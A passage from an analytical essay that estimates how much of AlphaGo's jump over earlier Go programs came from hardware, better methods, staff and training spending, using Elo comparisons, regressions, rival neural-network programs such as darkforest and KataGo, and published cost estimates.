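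His description of the smallest version is roughly right. That version's 252-point lead over Crazy Stone is about one dan grade on DeepMind's scale and means winning 81% of the games. Part of the lead came from the extra CPUs. At 100 Elo points per doubling of compute, Crazy Stone would have gained about 60 points from 48 CPUs instead of 32. Zen was 293 points behind, but it ran on only eight CPUs, the most this version of the program supported on one machine. Grace estimates that a sixfold speedup adds about 260 points in the middle of the range, so a Zen able to use 48 CPUs might have come close to the one-GPU AlphaGo.

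The argument weakens once AlphaGo has a second GPU. With two GPUs in one machine, it leads Crazy Stone by 809 points, enough to win 99% of games, and the 176-GPU cluster adds only another 402. Brundage's conclusion therefore depends on the one configuration in which the networks probably had too little processing power.

Whether a few GPUs count as hardware or as part of the method is debatable. Crazy Stone had no use for a GPU because it had no large network to run on one. On the same machine, with GPUs available to any program that could use them, AlphaGo's advantage was nearly 1,000 points. With only 32 CPUs, its networks would have been extremely slow, and its method might have shown no advantage.

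Brundage suggested that it would have been more informative to run Crazy Stone or the latest version of Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, or to compare AlphaGo on equivalent hardware with darkfmcts3, a Facebook program that also ran neural networks on GPUs. Neither comparison seems to have been published.

Brundage extended the relationship between GPUs and ratings in DeepMind's data to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, close to the conditions of the coming match, and forecast a rating of around 3,500, Lee Sedol's level. He warned that this assumed steady returns to hardware and that DeepMind would also improve the program. AlphaGo Lee's rating turned out to be 3,739 at five seconds a move. DeepMind's five months of improvements, which included new chips, therefore raised the rating more than Brundage had projected from a 150-fold increase in thinking time.

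### A stronger program on fewer chips

| Version | Match hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, Master and Zero each ran on a single machine with four TPUs (tensor processing units), chips that Google designed for neural networks. Andy Okun, who covered the match against Ke Jie, reported that AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, told the audience that Master used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation and ran on one TPU. Four is the more plausible number, because a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs is about five.

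AlphaGo Zero used a twelfth as many chips in matches as AlphaGo Lee. At 100 points per doubling of hardware, this should have lowered the rating by about 360 points, but the rating rose by 1,446. Even if rating AlphaGo through games between its own versions doubled the apparent gain, Zero was still more than 700 points stronger. Zero's network also reached a rating of 3,055 without any search, according to DeepMind's 2017 paper, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan running on its whole cluster.

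The step from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee is harder to interpret because Fan ran on GPUs and Lee on TPUs. *Doing More with More*, a set of slides hosted by Nvidia, cites DeepMind's figures for the chips' power ratings, about 40 kilowatts for Fan and 10 kilowatts for Lee. Lee didn't necessarily do less computation, since TPUs do more of a network's arithmetic per watt than the older GPUs. It is therefore unclear how much of the 595-point gain between these versions came from faster chips.

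Match hardware can't explain the strength of the versions after AlphaGo Lee, but training compute could. Each move in AlphaGo Zero's training games came from a search of 1,600 simulations, and the network learned to predict the outcome of those searches. Okun reports that Master also learned from games that earlier versions had played against themselves. These versions therefore did during training some of the calculation that AlphaGo Fan would have had to do during a match. A network that is stronger on four chips may have had a better learning method or just much more practice, and we can't tell which from these ratings.

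AlphaGo Zero shows that the cluster was replaceable, and that DeepMind replaced it within two years. It doesn't show that the cluster was unimportant in 2015, because DeepMind's networks were weaker then and more search partly made up for their errors.

### What a doubling was worth to other programs

Grace's figure of around 100 points per doubling comes from experiments in which programs played with different numbers of playouts. Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly tested their program Pachi against another Go program, repeatedly doubling Pachi's playouts, and each doubling brought a smaller gain than the one before. Versions that ran on clusters gained even less. A 2008 experiment with MoGo and a weaker program, FatMan, had similar results. In the middle of the range, a program won about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the compute, which corresponds to a 108-point lead.

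The 2008 experiment also illustrates what a better method is worth. To make the two programs equally strong at the start, the testers gave MoGo 64 playouts a move and FatMan 1,024. FatMan thus needed 16 times as many playouts, or four doublings, to match MoGo. (The difference in time was probably smaller, since a more knowledgeable playout takes longer.)

The measured gains from more computation vary much more for neural-network programs. AlphaGo gained 56 points per doubling of its GPUs between the single machine and the cluster. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), the paper on Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, reports a gain of about 200 points for each doubling of the simulations per move, even for the final version of the network. The two results need not conflict, because doubling the GPUs in a cluster less than doubles the search. The machines have to coordinate, which leaves some of the new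 capacity unused.

The choice of opponent matters at least as much. In Wang and colleagues' results, Pachi with ten times as many simulations gained about 190 points per doubling against other programs but only 73 against humans. Grace's figure of 100 is a reasonable middle value.

### The regression by Thompson and colleagues

Thompson and colleagues took another approach and compared the compute of many different programs. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of 104 Go programs since 1990:

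rating = 1,501 + 246 × log10(compute)

Compute here is measured in billions of arithmetic operations per second. A program with ten times the compute of another is on average 246 points stronger, which is 74 points per doubling. Differences in compute account for 49% of the variance in the ratings (R² = 0.49), and individual programs typically deviate from the fitted line by almost 400 points.

Thompson and colleagues conclude from such figures that compute accounts for half or more of the improvement in Go and the other fields they studied. But R² measures how closely the programs follow the line, not how much of their progress compute caused. If hardware and programming ideas had improved in perfect step, R² would be 1 even if the hardware had contributed nothing.

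This is a serious problem because compute and ratings both rose over time. Thompson and colleagues estimate that compute grew by 0.29 powers of ten a year, nearly doubling annually, while ratings rose by 84 points a year. Dividing 84 by 0.29 gives 290 points per tenfold increase in compute, whatever the cause of the improvement. The fitted value of 246 is 85% of that, so most of it could come from the two trends rising over the same decades.

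They repeated the analysis on differences between successive programs to remove the shared trend. A tenfold increase in compute then goes with a gain of 209 points, with an R² of 0.24. This is better evidence that compute matters. But a new program may run on a larger machine and also use a better method, as AlphaGo did, and the estimated effect of compute then includes gains from the method.

Thompson and colleagues base their claim about causes mainly on experiments by people in each field. In Go, these are experiments like those Baudiš and Gailly ran, which show that more compute makes a given program stronger but not that the gain is 246 points.

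Some of the study's numbers also contradict each other. Thompson and colleagues state in one place that the compute used by Go programs has grown about one hundred billion-fold since 1990, and in another that it has grown 390 million-fold. At 0.29 powers of ten a year, growth by the smaller factor would take 30 years and growth by the larger one 38. Only the smaller factor is possible at that rate, because the study appeared in 2022. Their figures for chess differ even more, with a factor of 100 million in one place and 140 in another.

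The rating scale is also uncertain. If the points are European, a tenfold increase in compute is worth almost two and a half grades, or 566 points on DeepMind's scale instead of 246. But the data may mix several scales, in which case no single conversion would be correct.

The amount of compute AlphaGo used is also uncertain. To compare it with Deep Blue, Thompson and colleagues added up 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs and counted each chip as 16 processors. They acknowledge that this count may be far too low, since a single TPU has about 65,000 multiplying units. The total also combines the largest configuration DeepMind tested in 2015 with the chips AlphaGo Lee used in 2016.

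### Dividing the gap

Applying the regression to AlphaGo Fan requires choosing how many CPUs each GPU counts as. If every chip counts equally, AlphaGo Fan had 43 times Crazy Stone's compute. If a GPU counts as a hundred CPUs, which is about the right order of magnitude for raw arithmetic in 2015, it had nearly 600 times as much. The table uses both values.

| Estimate | Elo from hardware | Share of the 1,211 | Elo left for method |
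|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster compared with eight GPUs | 250 | 21% | 961 |
| Cluster compared with two GPUs | 402 | 33% | 809 |
| Cluster compared with one GPU, Brundage's version | 959 | 79% | 252 |
| Crazy Stone on 1,202 CPUs, 100 points per doubling | 523 | 43% | 688 |
| Regression, a GPU counted as one CPU | 402 | 33% | 809 |
| Regression, a GPU counted as 100 CPUs | 681 | 56% | 530 |

Christiano allows one stone, or 230 points, for hardware, which is close to the figure in the first row. That row understates the role of hardware, because the single machine already had eight GPUs and the older programs had none. The row for Brundage's version overstates it for the reasons given above.

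The Crazy Stone row is the most useful because it estimates how strong an older program would have been with AlphaGo's CPUs. This is an upper limit, since gains shrink with each doubling and clusters are less efficient than single machines. On this estimate, the method accounts for at least 688 points. The regression rows are the least reliable. If the slope is in European points, they rise to 925 and 1,567 points, and the second is larger than the whole gap.

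Based on these numbers, hardware accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap between AlphaGo Fan and Crazy Stone. The share would be larger if even two GPUs counted as extraordinary equipment for a Go program. The division can't be exact because the networks needed the GPUs, which had no other use in the program.

A comparison that subtracts hardware from AlphaGo's lead should also subtract it from the trend, since earlier programs ran on better machines every few years. Grace estimates that hardware accounted for around half of the progress in Go, which leaves about 100 of Christiano's 200 points a year for better methods. The 688 to 809 points that AlphaGo Fan's method added then equal seven or eight years of progress in methods. AlphaGo's full lead over Crazy Stone in October 2015 equaled six years of progress from all causes. The jump in method would look larger still if hardware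 had contributed more than half of the earlier progress. With the regression's figure of 85%, only 30 points a year are left for methods, and the 809 points would equal 27 years of progress in methods.

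## Rival neural-network programs before and after AlphaGo

In December 2014, ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, two research groups independently published neural networks that could choose Go moves. One group included DeepMind staff, and the other was two researchers in Edinburgh with a single graphics card. If better methods account for half or more of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, it matters how much of the method was already public and how soon others could have developed the rest.

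### The networks of December 2014

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network to predict the moves of strong players. It picked the expert's move in 41.1% of positions from professional games and 44.4% of positions from KGS games. The best earlier results they knew of were 36.9% and 40.9%. Training took four days on one GPU. Earlier move predictors had generally been poor players, but this network, playing whole games without looking ahead, won 85% to 91% of its games against GnuGo. It won 12% to 14% against Fuego, a Monte Carlo program that had ten seconds a move. They estimated the network's strength at 4 to 5 kyu.

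*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), by Maddison, Huang and colleagues at the University of Toronto, DeepMind and Google Brain, describes a twelve-layer network that used 50 GPUs. The network predicted 55% of moves. Aja Huang, a 6-dan amateur who later worked on AlphaGo, scored 52% on a sample of the same positions. The network beat GnuGo in 97% of games. Against Pachi, it won 47% of games when Pachi had 10,000 playouts a move, but only 11% when Pachi had 100,000.

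The accuracy figures overstate the difference between the two networks. Clark and Storkey withheld the preceding moves from theirs because they wanted it to choose moves based on the whole position rather than simply play near the last stone. Scores against the same version of Fuego at ten seconds a move are a fairer comparison. Maddison's network won 33% of those games, although its opponent had faster processor cores. That is roughly 200 Elo points better than Clark and Storkey's result, or about one grade.

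Clark and Storkey called adding a network to a full Go program "the most obvious next step" and thought such a program could surpass the existing ones. Maddison and colleagues had already tried it. Their tree search kept running while a GPU evaluated new positions in batches of 128, and the network's output reached the tree about 0.15 seconds late. With 100,000 playouts a move, this program beat the network alone in 87% of games. AlphaGo's search later used its policy network in much the same way.

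By the end of 2014, anyone who followed the literature could have known that DeepMind was working on Go and that a network without search could compete with a Monte Carlo program running a reduced search. Some people expected fast progress. At a conference in 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most.

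### Darkforest and Zen19X

Other programmers took up the idea within months. In April 2015 Detlef Schmicker released a trained network on the computer Go mailing list. In May, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu began work at Facebook on a program called darkforest, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017).

Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained their best networks to predict the next three moves instead of one, which gives the network more to learn from in each position. Training took about two weeks on four GPUs. Prediction accuracy rose two percentage points over Maddison's network, to 57%, matching AlphaGo's policy network, but playing strength rose much more. The table converts each network's score against Pachi into an Elo difference. The networks played without search, while Pachi ran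 100,000 playouts a move.

| Network | Date | Wins against Pachi | Elo relative to Pachi | KGS rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues | December 2014 | 11% | −363 | – |
| darkforest | August 2015 | 27% | −170 | 1 kyu to 1 dan |
| darkfores1 | November 2015 | 59% | +63 | 2 dan |
| darkfores2 | late 2015 | 73% | +169 | 3 dan |

DeepMind's policy networks were 219 points above Pachi when trained on human games and about 300 above it after self-play. Pachi's version and settings differed between these tests, so the gaps are approximate. Even so, two researchers who started in May 2015 seem to have come within 50 to 130 points of DeepMind's policy networks.

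Tian and Zhu did much less well once they added search. The resulting program, darkfmcts3, ran on 44 GPUs and took 13 seconds a move. It held a stable 5 dan on KGS, about level with the top programs of the time. It won one game and lost one against a Korean 6-dan professional who gave it four stones, a performance between 4 and 5 dan by Wedd's rules. With 64 GPUs it came third in the KGS tournament of January 2016, behind Zen and DolBaram. Tian and Zhu write that it would have come first if a time-management bug hadn't made it lose a game it was winning against Zen.

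Like darkfmcts3, AlphaGo's variant without the value network combined a policy network with playouts. Running on eight GPUs, it beat Crazy Stone in 98% of games. It never played darkfmcts3, but these results suggest a gap of several hundred points between them. Part of the reason may be how darkfmcts3 used its network. It searched the network's three to five most probable moves but ignored their probabilities during the search, whereas AlphaGo used the probabilities to guide the whole search. Tian and Zhu note one drawback of their method: the shortlist may leave out a local move that saves or kills a group. Their playouts were also slightly weaker than Pachi's. Much of AlphaGo's strength therefore came from details that nobody could have learned from the 2014 papers.

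Zen's programmers made the other public advance. Brundage cites reports that neural networks were behind Zen19X's brief rise to the 7-dan range in January 2016. Zen reached that rank a day after DeepMind announced its result, so its programmers are very unlikely to have copied the improvement from AlphaGo. Zen19X was one grade above Crazy Stone. If it is used as the baseline instead, AlphaGo Fan's lead falls from 1,215 points to 985, or from about six years of progress to five at 200 points a year.

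Policy networks would thus have arrived without AlphaGo, and they were already ending the stagnation on KGS. But neither darkforest nor the work published in 2014 had a value network. Without AlphaGo, programs would probably have kept improving through 2016 from 6 or 7 dan, and the time they took to reach Lee Sedol's level would have depended mostly on when someone else got a value network to work.

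### Small technical steps and a large jump

In a passage quoted by *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Yudkowsky grants that AlphaGo contained very little innovation if one counts everything it shared with earlier AI, including the chips and the matrix arithmetic, but he argues that it still broke the trend in Go. One can list any number of incremental precursors, he writes, but "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". A predecessor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability.

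The experiments of 2014 and 2015 support the part about small steps. Maddison and colleagues trained networks of different sizes and tested each one against GnuGo:

| Layers | Filters per layer | Moves predicted | Wins against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Seemingly modest technical changes produced very large differences in playing strength. The last four networks differ only in depth, but the strongest is seven percentage points more accurate than the weakest and more than 500 Elo points stronger. Tian and Zhu gained about as much Elo over Maddison's network with a two-point increase in accuracy.

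How sudden AlphaGo looks on a graph depends on what one plots. On a graph of the best program at each date, the networks of 2014 and 2015 don't appear, because Zen and Crazy Stone were stronger, so nothing foreshadows AlphaGo. A separate line for networks without search climbs from about 360 points below Pachi to 170 above it in a year. That is more than twice the 200 points a year that Christiano took as the old trend, and the line has several data points. Somebody who drew it in the autumn of 2015 would have had reason to doubt that the old trend would continue, but not to expect a win over a professional that October.

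Yudkowsky also undercounts what was new. Rival programs lacked the value network, and removing it in DeepMind's ablations lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points. The large cluster also contributed to the jump but was not an insight, so AlphaGo's performance does not measure what one more insight can do by itself.

A 2025 online reply disputed a similar account, in which programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating the best human within six months. According to the reply, Zen was already 5 dan in 2011, better than the vast majority of hobbyists, and by 2014 it was probably a useful sparring partner even for people preparing to qualify as professionals. Lee Sedol still won a game in March 2016. These points are fair, and they show that computers were not hopeless at Go before DeepMind arrived. They don't answer Yudkowsky, however, because the years programs spent at strong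 amateur level make the departure from the trend look more abrupt.

### Progress inside DeepMind

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AlphaGo* dates the start of DeepMind's project to 2014, before the match with Fan Hui. The earliest strength estimate is for the network of December 2014. GnuGo is rated 431 on DeepMind's scale, so a 97% score against it puts the network without search at about 1,050. The network's 11% score against Pachi puts it nearer 935. Adding search gained some 330 points, which brought the program to roughly 1,300, about Pachi's level. The later ratings come from DeepMind's papers of 2016 and 2017.

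| Period | Gain in Elo | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 to October 2015 (AlphaGo Fan) | about 1,840 | 184 |
| October 2015 to March 2016 (AlphaGo Lee) | 595 | 119 |
| March 2016 to January 2017 (AlphaGo Master) | 1,119 | 112 |
| January to October 2017 (AlphaGo Zero) | 327 | 36 |

The old trend was 200 points a year, or about 17 a month. DeepMind's programs improved at seven to eleven times that pace for about two years, and then more slowly. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, but the program may have existed for some time by then, in which case the last rate is too low. About 250 points of the gain in the first row came from moving from one machine to a cluster.

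If progress in the first period was even, DeepMind's program passed Crazy Stone around the spring of 2015, half a year before the match. DeepMind doesn't seem to have published ratings for the versions in between, so outsiders can't check this. But the ablations limit how uneven progress could have been. Even if the value network was added all at once and was worth its full 474 points, that would be only about a quarter of the gain over those ten months. The policy network, the most valuable part, already existed in December 2014.

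Two of the wiki page's questions remain open: how many designs DeepMind tried before it found this one, and how good the runner-up was. The known data points suggest that the program's strength began to climb steeply inside the company by late 2014, while the public record stood still until January 2016 and then rose by more than 1,200 points in one day. The internal climb was smoother than the public one, but still far above the earlier trend.

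### The programs that caught up

In *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the open-source program Leela Zero, describes the history as a series of jumps: tree search in 2006, then neural networks, which several teams quickly found to work in Go, and then better ways for programs to learn from their own games. He thinks the outcome was settled in 2006, because from then on faster hardware always meant stronger programs. The standstill on KGS after March 2012 counts against this view, at least as a forecast of timing.

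Rivals did not match DeepMind quickly. In March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap, Zen needed a three-stone handicap to beat Kobayashi Koichi, a 9-dan professional of an older generation. computer-go.info's list of tournaments between programs shows Zen winning two events on KGS in the autumn of 2017, one of which had only two entrants. Fine Art, a program by the Chinese company Tencent, won the 18-entrant AI Ryusei tournament in Tokyo that December. These wins don't show how Zen or Fine Art compared with AlphaGo, and neither program was open to inspection.

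Facebook produced the first solid evidence of a program as strong as AlphaGo. *ELF OpenGo* reports that a prototype won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals in April 2018. The program ran on a single GPU with 50 seconds a move, while the humans had no time limit and extra pay for a win. Games typically took three or four hours. These conditions were much better for the humans than those of the fast online games that AlphaGo Master won. The program never fully mastered ladders, which are chases across the board that require long but simple look-ahead, and its estimate of its chances of winning sometimes dropped suddenly in the middle of a game.

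The prototype also played Leela Zero, whose training depends on volunteers donating GPU time, and won 980 games to 18, a lead of about 700 Elo points. Leela Zero later overtook ELF OpenGo. Tencent also released PhoenixGo, a program based on the AlphaGo Zero design, and according to Plaat its trained network is available too.

The computation needed to train a strong program then fell sharply. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo from random play for 19 days on an average of 27 GPUs. It beat ELF OpenGo's final model in three matches of 400 games, by 69 to 96 Elo points. *Updates and a New Run*, a post by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, rates the resulting program as comparable to the other top open-source programs.

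| Program | Evidence of strength | Date | Time after AlphaGo Lee's match | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | first of 18 programs at AI Ryusei | December 2017 | 1 year 9 months | unknown |
| ELF OpenGo | 20–0 against top professionals | April 2018 | 2 years 1 month | 74 GPU-years (final model) |
| Leela Zero | 700 Elo below ELF OpenGo in April 2018, above it later | 2018 onward | over 2 years | at least ten times KataGo's |
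| KataGo | 69 to 96 Elo above ELF OpenGo | 2019 | over 3 years | 1.4 GPU-years |

ELF OpenGo came only six months after AlphaGo Zero was published in October 2017. *ELF OpenGo* calls the final model "arguably comparable" to the smaller AlphaGo Zero network, which beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days' training. AlphaGo Lee was between 5 and 11.5 years ahead of the old trend, depending on the baseline, but an open-source program caught up with it in about two years.

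### What cheap copies show

KataGo is the best example of progress through better methods rather than more computing power. Wu puts DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go at 41 TPU-years and ELF OpenGo's at 74 GPU-years. KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's total. Zen took years to reach strong or top amateur level, but Wu notes that several people have used his code to reach it from scratch in days on single GPUs.

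To see where the saving came from, Wu switched off one improvement at a time in runs of about two days and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength. Each of the six improvements he tested sped up training by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.65, and together these factors multiply to about 9. Four of the improvements are general techniques, which account for a factor of 3.6. One of them uses a quick search for most moves in the training games and a full search for a few, because the network needs many finished games to learn who wins but careful searches to learn which moves are good. The other two improvements depend on Go. One teaches the network to predict who will own each point at the end as well as who wins. Wu suspects that 9 is too low because the techniques helped more as training went on, and that differences in engineering explain some of the rest of the saving.

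But all these programs used DeepMind's published method. Their developers knew that it worked, which matters a great deal when a run takes 2,000 GPUs, and they knew the size of the network and the main settings. They avoided most of the failed work that presumably preceded the published design. Even so, copying the method at first took a lot of hardware or a long time. Facebook's team used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. Leela Zero's volunteers used less hardware and took far longer, partly because of bugs that slowed learning over the first 10% to 15% of the run. A version that needed much less computing appeared more than a year after the first paper on AlphaGo Zero, and it relied on further improvements to the method.

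Reaching frontier strength then took much more compute again. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's later networks were trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the 19-day run.

The copies show that a program of AlphaGo's strength doesn't inherently require a large company's hardware, and that much of the compute used in 2017 made up for inefficient training. They provide little evidence about what it would have cost to find the method in 2015, when KataGo's techniques and GPUs were not available, so they don't show that DeepMind could have done without the money.

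### Did the old slope return?

The CGOS ratings might have settled how abrupt the change was. In July 2020, Yamashita graphed the server's highest rating over time. He described progress as slow from the arrival of Monte Carlo methods in 2006 until 2012, followed by a big jump on the full-size board in 2016, when deep learning came in. On the small 9×9 board, improvement looks very hard.

The missing years, 2012 to 2015, are the ones needed to see whether the rise began before AlphaGo, because gradual gains and a sudden leap would look the same after a four-year gap. KGS data fill part of the gap, and the leading program there gained one grade. The 2016 jump came from programs whose developers could read DeepMind's paper, so it shows how fast the method spread rather than how strong AlphaGo was. The time limit on the full board had also dropped from 20 to 15 minutes.

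The 9×9 result is more interesting than it looks. Small boards leave fewer moves to consider and shorter games to play out, so ordinary Monte Carlo search was presumably already good there, and a network had less to add. If so, the jump belongs to the full-size game, the one where the old programs were weakest. (A change in komi in 2016, from 7.5 to 7, makes even this comparison a little uncertain.)

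Ratings after 2016 are less trustworthy still. Coulom (2021), in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot*, reported that his newest network for Crazy Stone won almost all its games against the version he had connected three years earlier, but had a lower rating. He suspected that strong programs were losing to weak ones on time. Yamashita blamed both these losses and the many games between copies of the same program. He recalculated the list twice, first without the games lost on time and then also without games between related programs. The gap between the top program and ELF OpenGo's second network, limited to 800 playouts a move, was 1,076 points in the original list and 1,240 and 1,103 in the new ones. The top program changed with each recalculation. Both new lists still ranked the old Crazy Stone above the new one, which Coulom called "completely wrong".

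Coulom's direct comparison is more useful than any of the lists. If "almost 100%" means 95%, the new Crazy Stone was about 510 points stronger than the old one, a gain of 170 a year. If it means 99%, the gain was 800 points, or 270 a year. The old trend was 150 to 200 points a year. Games between two versions of one program tend to exaggerate the gain, and Crazy Stone wasn't the strongest program, so this shows one programmer's progress rather than the field's. The gap to ELF OpenGo gives a faster rate, perhaps 550 to 650 points a year from early 2019 to January 2021, but the leading programs could search much more than 800 playouts.

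Progress after 2018 was therefore probably slower than DeepMind's gains of 1,300 or more Elo points a year in 2015 and 2016. The CGOS data suggest that it remained faster than the pre-AlphaGo rate, but this is uncertain. Either way, programs did not return to the old trend line, because by 2018 they were already at a level that the pre-AlphaGo trend would not have reached for many years.

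## The resources DeepMind spent

Once DeepMind had published its method, other groups could train a program of AlphaGo's strength with much less computing power. Finding the method took more people and hardware than any earlier developer had put into Go. Brundage and Christiano argue that this spending accounts for much of AlphaGo's lead over the old trend. Testing their argument requires figures for what DeepMind and its predecessors spent, and most of those figures are rough.

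### Staff and sponsors

Grace found that individuals, pairs or university teams had developed most Go programs. Those she names include nine by individuals or pairs (Zen, Crazy Stone, Pachi, Steenvreter, Aya, Leela, MyGoFriend, Valkyria and The Many Faces of Go) and five by university groups (Fuego, Nomitan, Orego, Gommora and MoGo). Brundage puts AlphaGo's team at 15 to 20 people, which is consistent with DeepMind's 2016 paper, which lists 20 authors. He considers the project closer in scale to Deep Blue or to Watson, IBM's quiz-show computer, than to any earlier Go project.

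DeepMind thus had about ten times as many people as Zen or Crazy Stone, but not ten times as many as the whole field. The nine small programs alone had 9 to 18 developers, and there were others in the university groups. These developers weren't all active in the same years, and a two-person team can't draw fully on its competitors' work. Still, the number of people working on Go may only have doubled when DeepMind joined. The bigger change was that 15 to 20 of them worked on one program.

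Headcounts are a crude measure. Grace warns that even when a program belongs to one person, it isn't clear how much time that person spends on it or how many of its ideas are borrowed. She gives the example of the chess program Houdini, whose author worked alone but credited two open-source programs for much of its strength. Headcounts also leave out expertise. Brundage points out that David Silver and Aja Huang knew both Go and Go programming well, and that DeepMind hired Fan Hui after AlphaGo beat him. Brundage would have found the result more significant if DeepMind had simply applied its existing Atari program to Go.

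Outside money had gone mainly into tournaments. An article in the British Go Journal lists some early sponsors, including the software company Acornsoft, which paid for a contest on 13×13 boards between programs running on BBC Micro home computers, and the Unix user group Usenix, which began a series of tournaments in 1984. The Ing Foundation followed in 1987 with a contest whose top prize, for winning an even match, was worth more than a million US dollars. But the prize gave developers no money while they were working on their programs, and no program came close to winning it before the contest ended in 2000.

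Later sponsors did much the same. According to computer-go.info, the German company codecentric sponsored the 2015 match between Zen and Franz-Josef Dickhut, and from 2013 Japan's professional Go association helped organise yearly exhibition games. The hardware remained modest. At an exhibition in November 2012, Zen ran on a "home-made 30-core network". In August 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, Zen still played one of its matches without a GPU or a value network. Later that year it won one of three games against Cho Chikun, using 44 processor cores and four GPUs.

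University groups could sometimes borrow much larger machines. MoGo played on 800 cores in 2008 and on 512 cores of a Cray supercomputer in 2010. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and Brundage knew of no earlier Go program with as much computing power. MoGo had its large machines for exhibition matches, while DeepMind could use its hardware throughout development.

### Training data and training compute

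The human games that AlphaGo learned from were not scarce. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018), a guest post for AI Impacts, quotes DeepMind's description of the data, which came from 160,000 KGS games, more than a third of them played with a handicap. Brundage suspected that this collection had helped AlphaGo and wanted to adjust for it, although he hadn't checked what data rival programs used. Clark and Storkey trained a network on KGS games in 2014 with a single graphics card, so the data gave DeepMind little advantage over them. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero trained without human games.

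Producing self-play games and learning from them took a lot of computation. The 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues gives the time for each stage of training.

| Stage | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, human games | 50 GPUs for about three weeks | 1,050 |
| Policy network, 1.28 million self-play games | 50 GPUs for one day | 50 |
| Value network, 30 million positions | 50 GPUs for one week | 350 |

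The total is 1,450 GPU-days. It leaves out the time spent playing the 30 million games that supplied the value network's training positions. At 150 moves a game and 4.8 milliseconds per policy network evaluation, those games would take another 250 GPU-days, or fewer if the GPUs evaluated positions in batches. AlphaGo Fan's training took perhaps 1,700 GPU-days in all. Tian and Zhu's training run for Facebook's darkforest took 56 GPU-days.

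Some of DeepMind's extra compute added little strength. DeepMind used about 19 times as many GPU-days as Tian and Zhu to train its policy network on human games, but its network was only about 50 Elo points stronger than theirs when neither program used search.

The value network was harder for a small team to copy. Together with the self-play stage before it, it needed up to 650 GPU-days, which would have taken a researcher with one graphics card nearly two years. Facebook could have done the same work in about ten days on the 64 GPUs that darkforest used for its tournament in January 2016.

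Training AlphaGo Fan was also inexpensive. At about a dollar per GPU-hour, roughly the cloud price at the time, 1,700 GPU-days would cost about $41,000, much less than a year's pay for one engineer. This estimate covers only the networks DeepMind ended up using. Nobody outside the company knows how many other designs it trained and discarded, and those could have cost many times more.

Training AlphaGo Zero used an estimated 200 to 1,100 times as much computation as training AlphaGo Fan, although Zero needed far less hardware to play a match. Carey uses OpenAI's estimate of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for Zero's training, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. Training Fan took between 1.7 and 8.5 petaflop/s-days if a 2015 GPU performed between one and five trillion operations per second in practice.

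The increase came from more computation per move, not from more games. Carey writes that the original AlphaGo needed about a tenth as many games as Zero, hundreds of thousands instead of millions, but that counts only the human games. Including the 30 million games for the value network, AlphaGo Fan used about six times as many games as the 4.9 million that Zero played in its three-day run. AlphaGo Fan's self-play games took about one network evaluation per move, whereas Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations for every move. At 150 moves a game, that comes to 4.5 billion evaluations for AlphaGo Fan's games and more than a trillion for Zero's three-day run.

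### What AlphaGo Zero cost

The most detailed published estimate is Carey's figure of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run. He arrived at it in two ways:

- DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had trained Zero on hardware that cost as much as $35 million and that other projects also used. After allowing for that other use and for costs such as electricity, Carey put the total at $10–30 million.
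- At the public price of $6.50 an hour for a cloud TPU, the final run would have cost $35 million. Carey assumed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of that, which makes about $3 million for the final run and $3–10 million for the whole experiment.

The two ranges meet at $10 million, so any figure from $3 million to $30 million would be consistent with his reasoning. The upper end depends on how much of the hardware's price is attributed to Zero, and the lower end depends on his guess about Google's internal costs. The $35 million figure appears in both calculations by coincidence.

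The second method's estimate may be too high. At $6.50 an hour, $35 million buys about 610 TPU-years, while Wu estimated that the main AlphaZero run for Go used 41. This gap doesn't prove that Carey was wrong, because the two programs had different training runs and the cloud TPUs may not have been the same chips as DeepMind's. But it suggests treating his figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

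His estimate also excludes salaries. Assuming 15 to 20 people cost the company $300,000 a year each, two years of their work comes to $9–12 million, about as much as the computing. Staff was probably the larger expense for AlphaGo Fan, because its networks were so cheap to train. These sums were small for Google. Ten million dollars is 0.06% of its 2017 research and development budget, which Carey gives as $16.6 billion.

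### The argument from investment

The argument that Brundage made in 2016, and Christiano in 2021, has three steps:

1. Before DeepMind, people had put very little money or staff into Go programs.
2. More staff, data and hardware improve a program by an amount that one can at least roughly predict.
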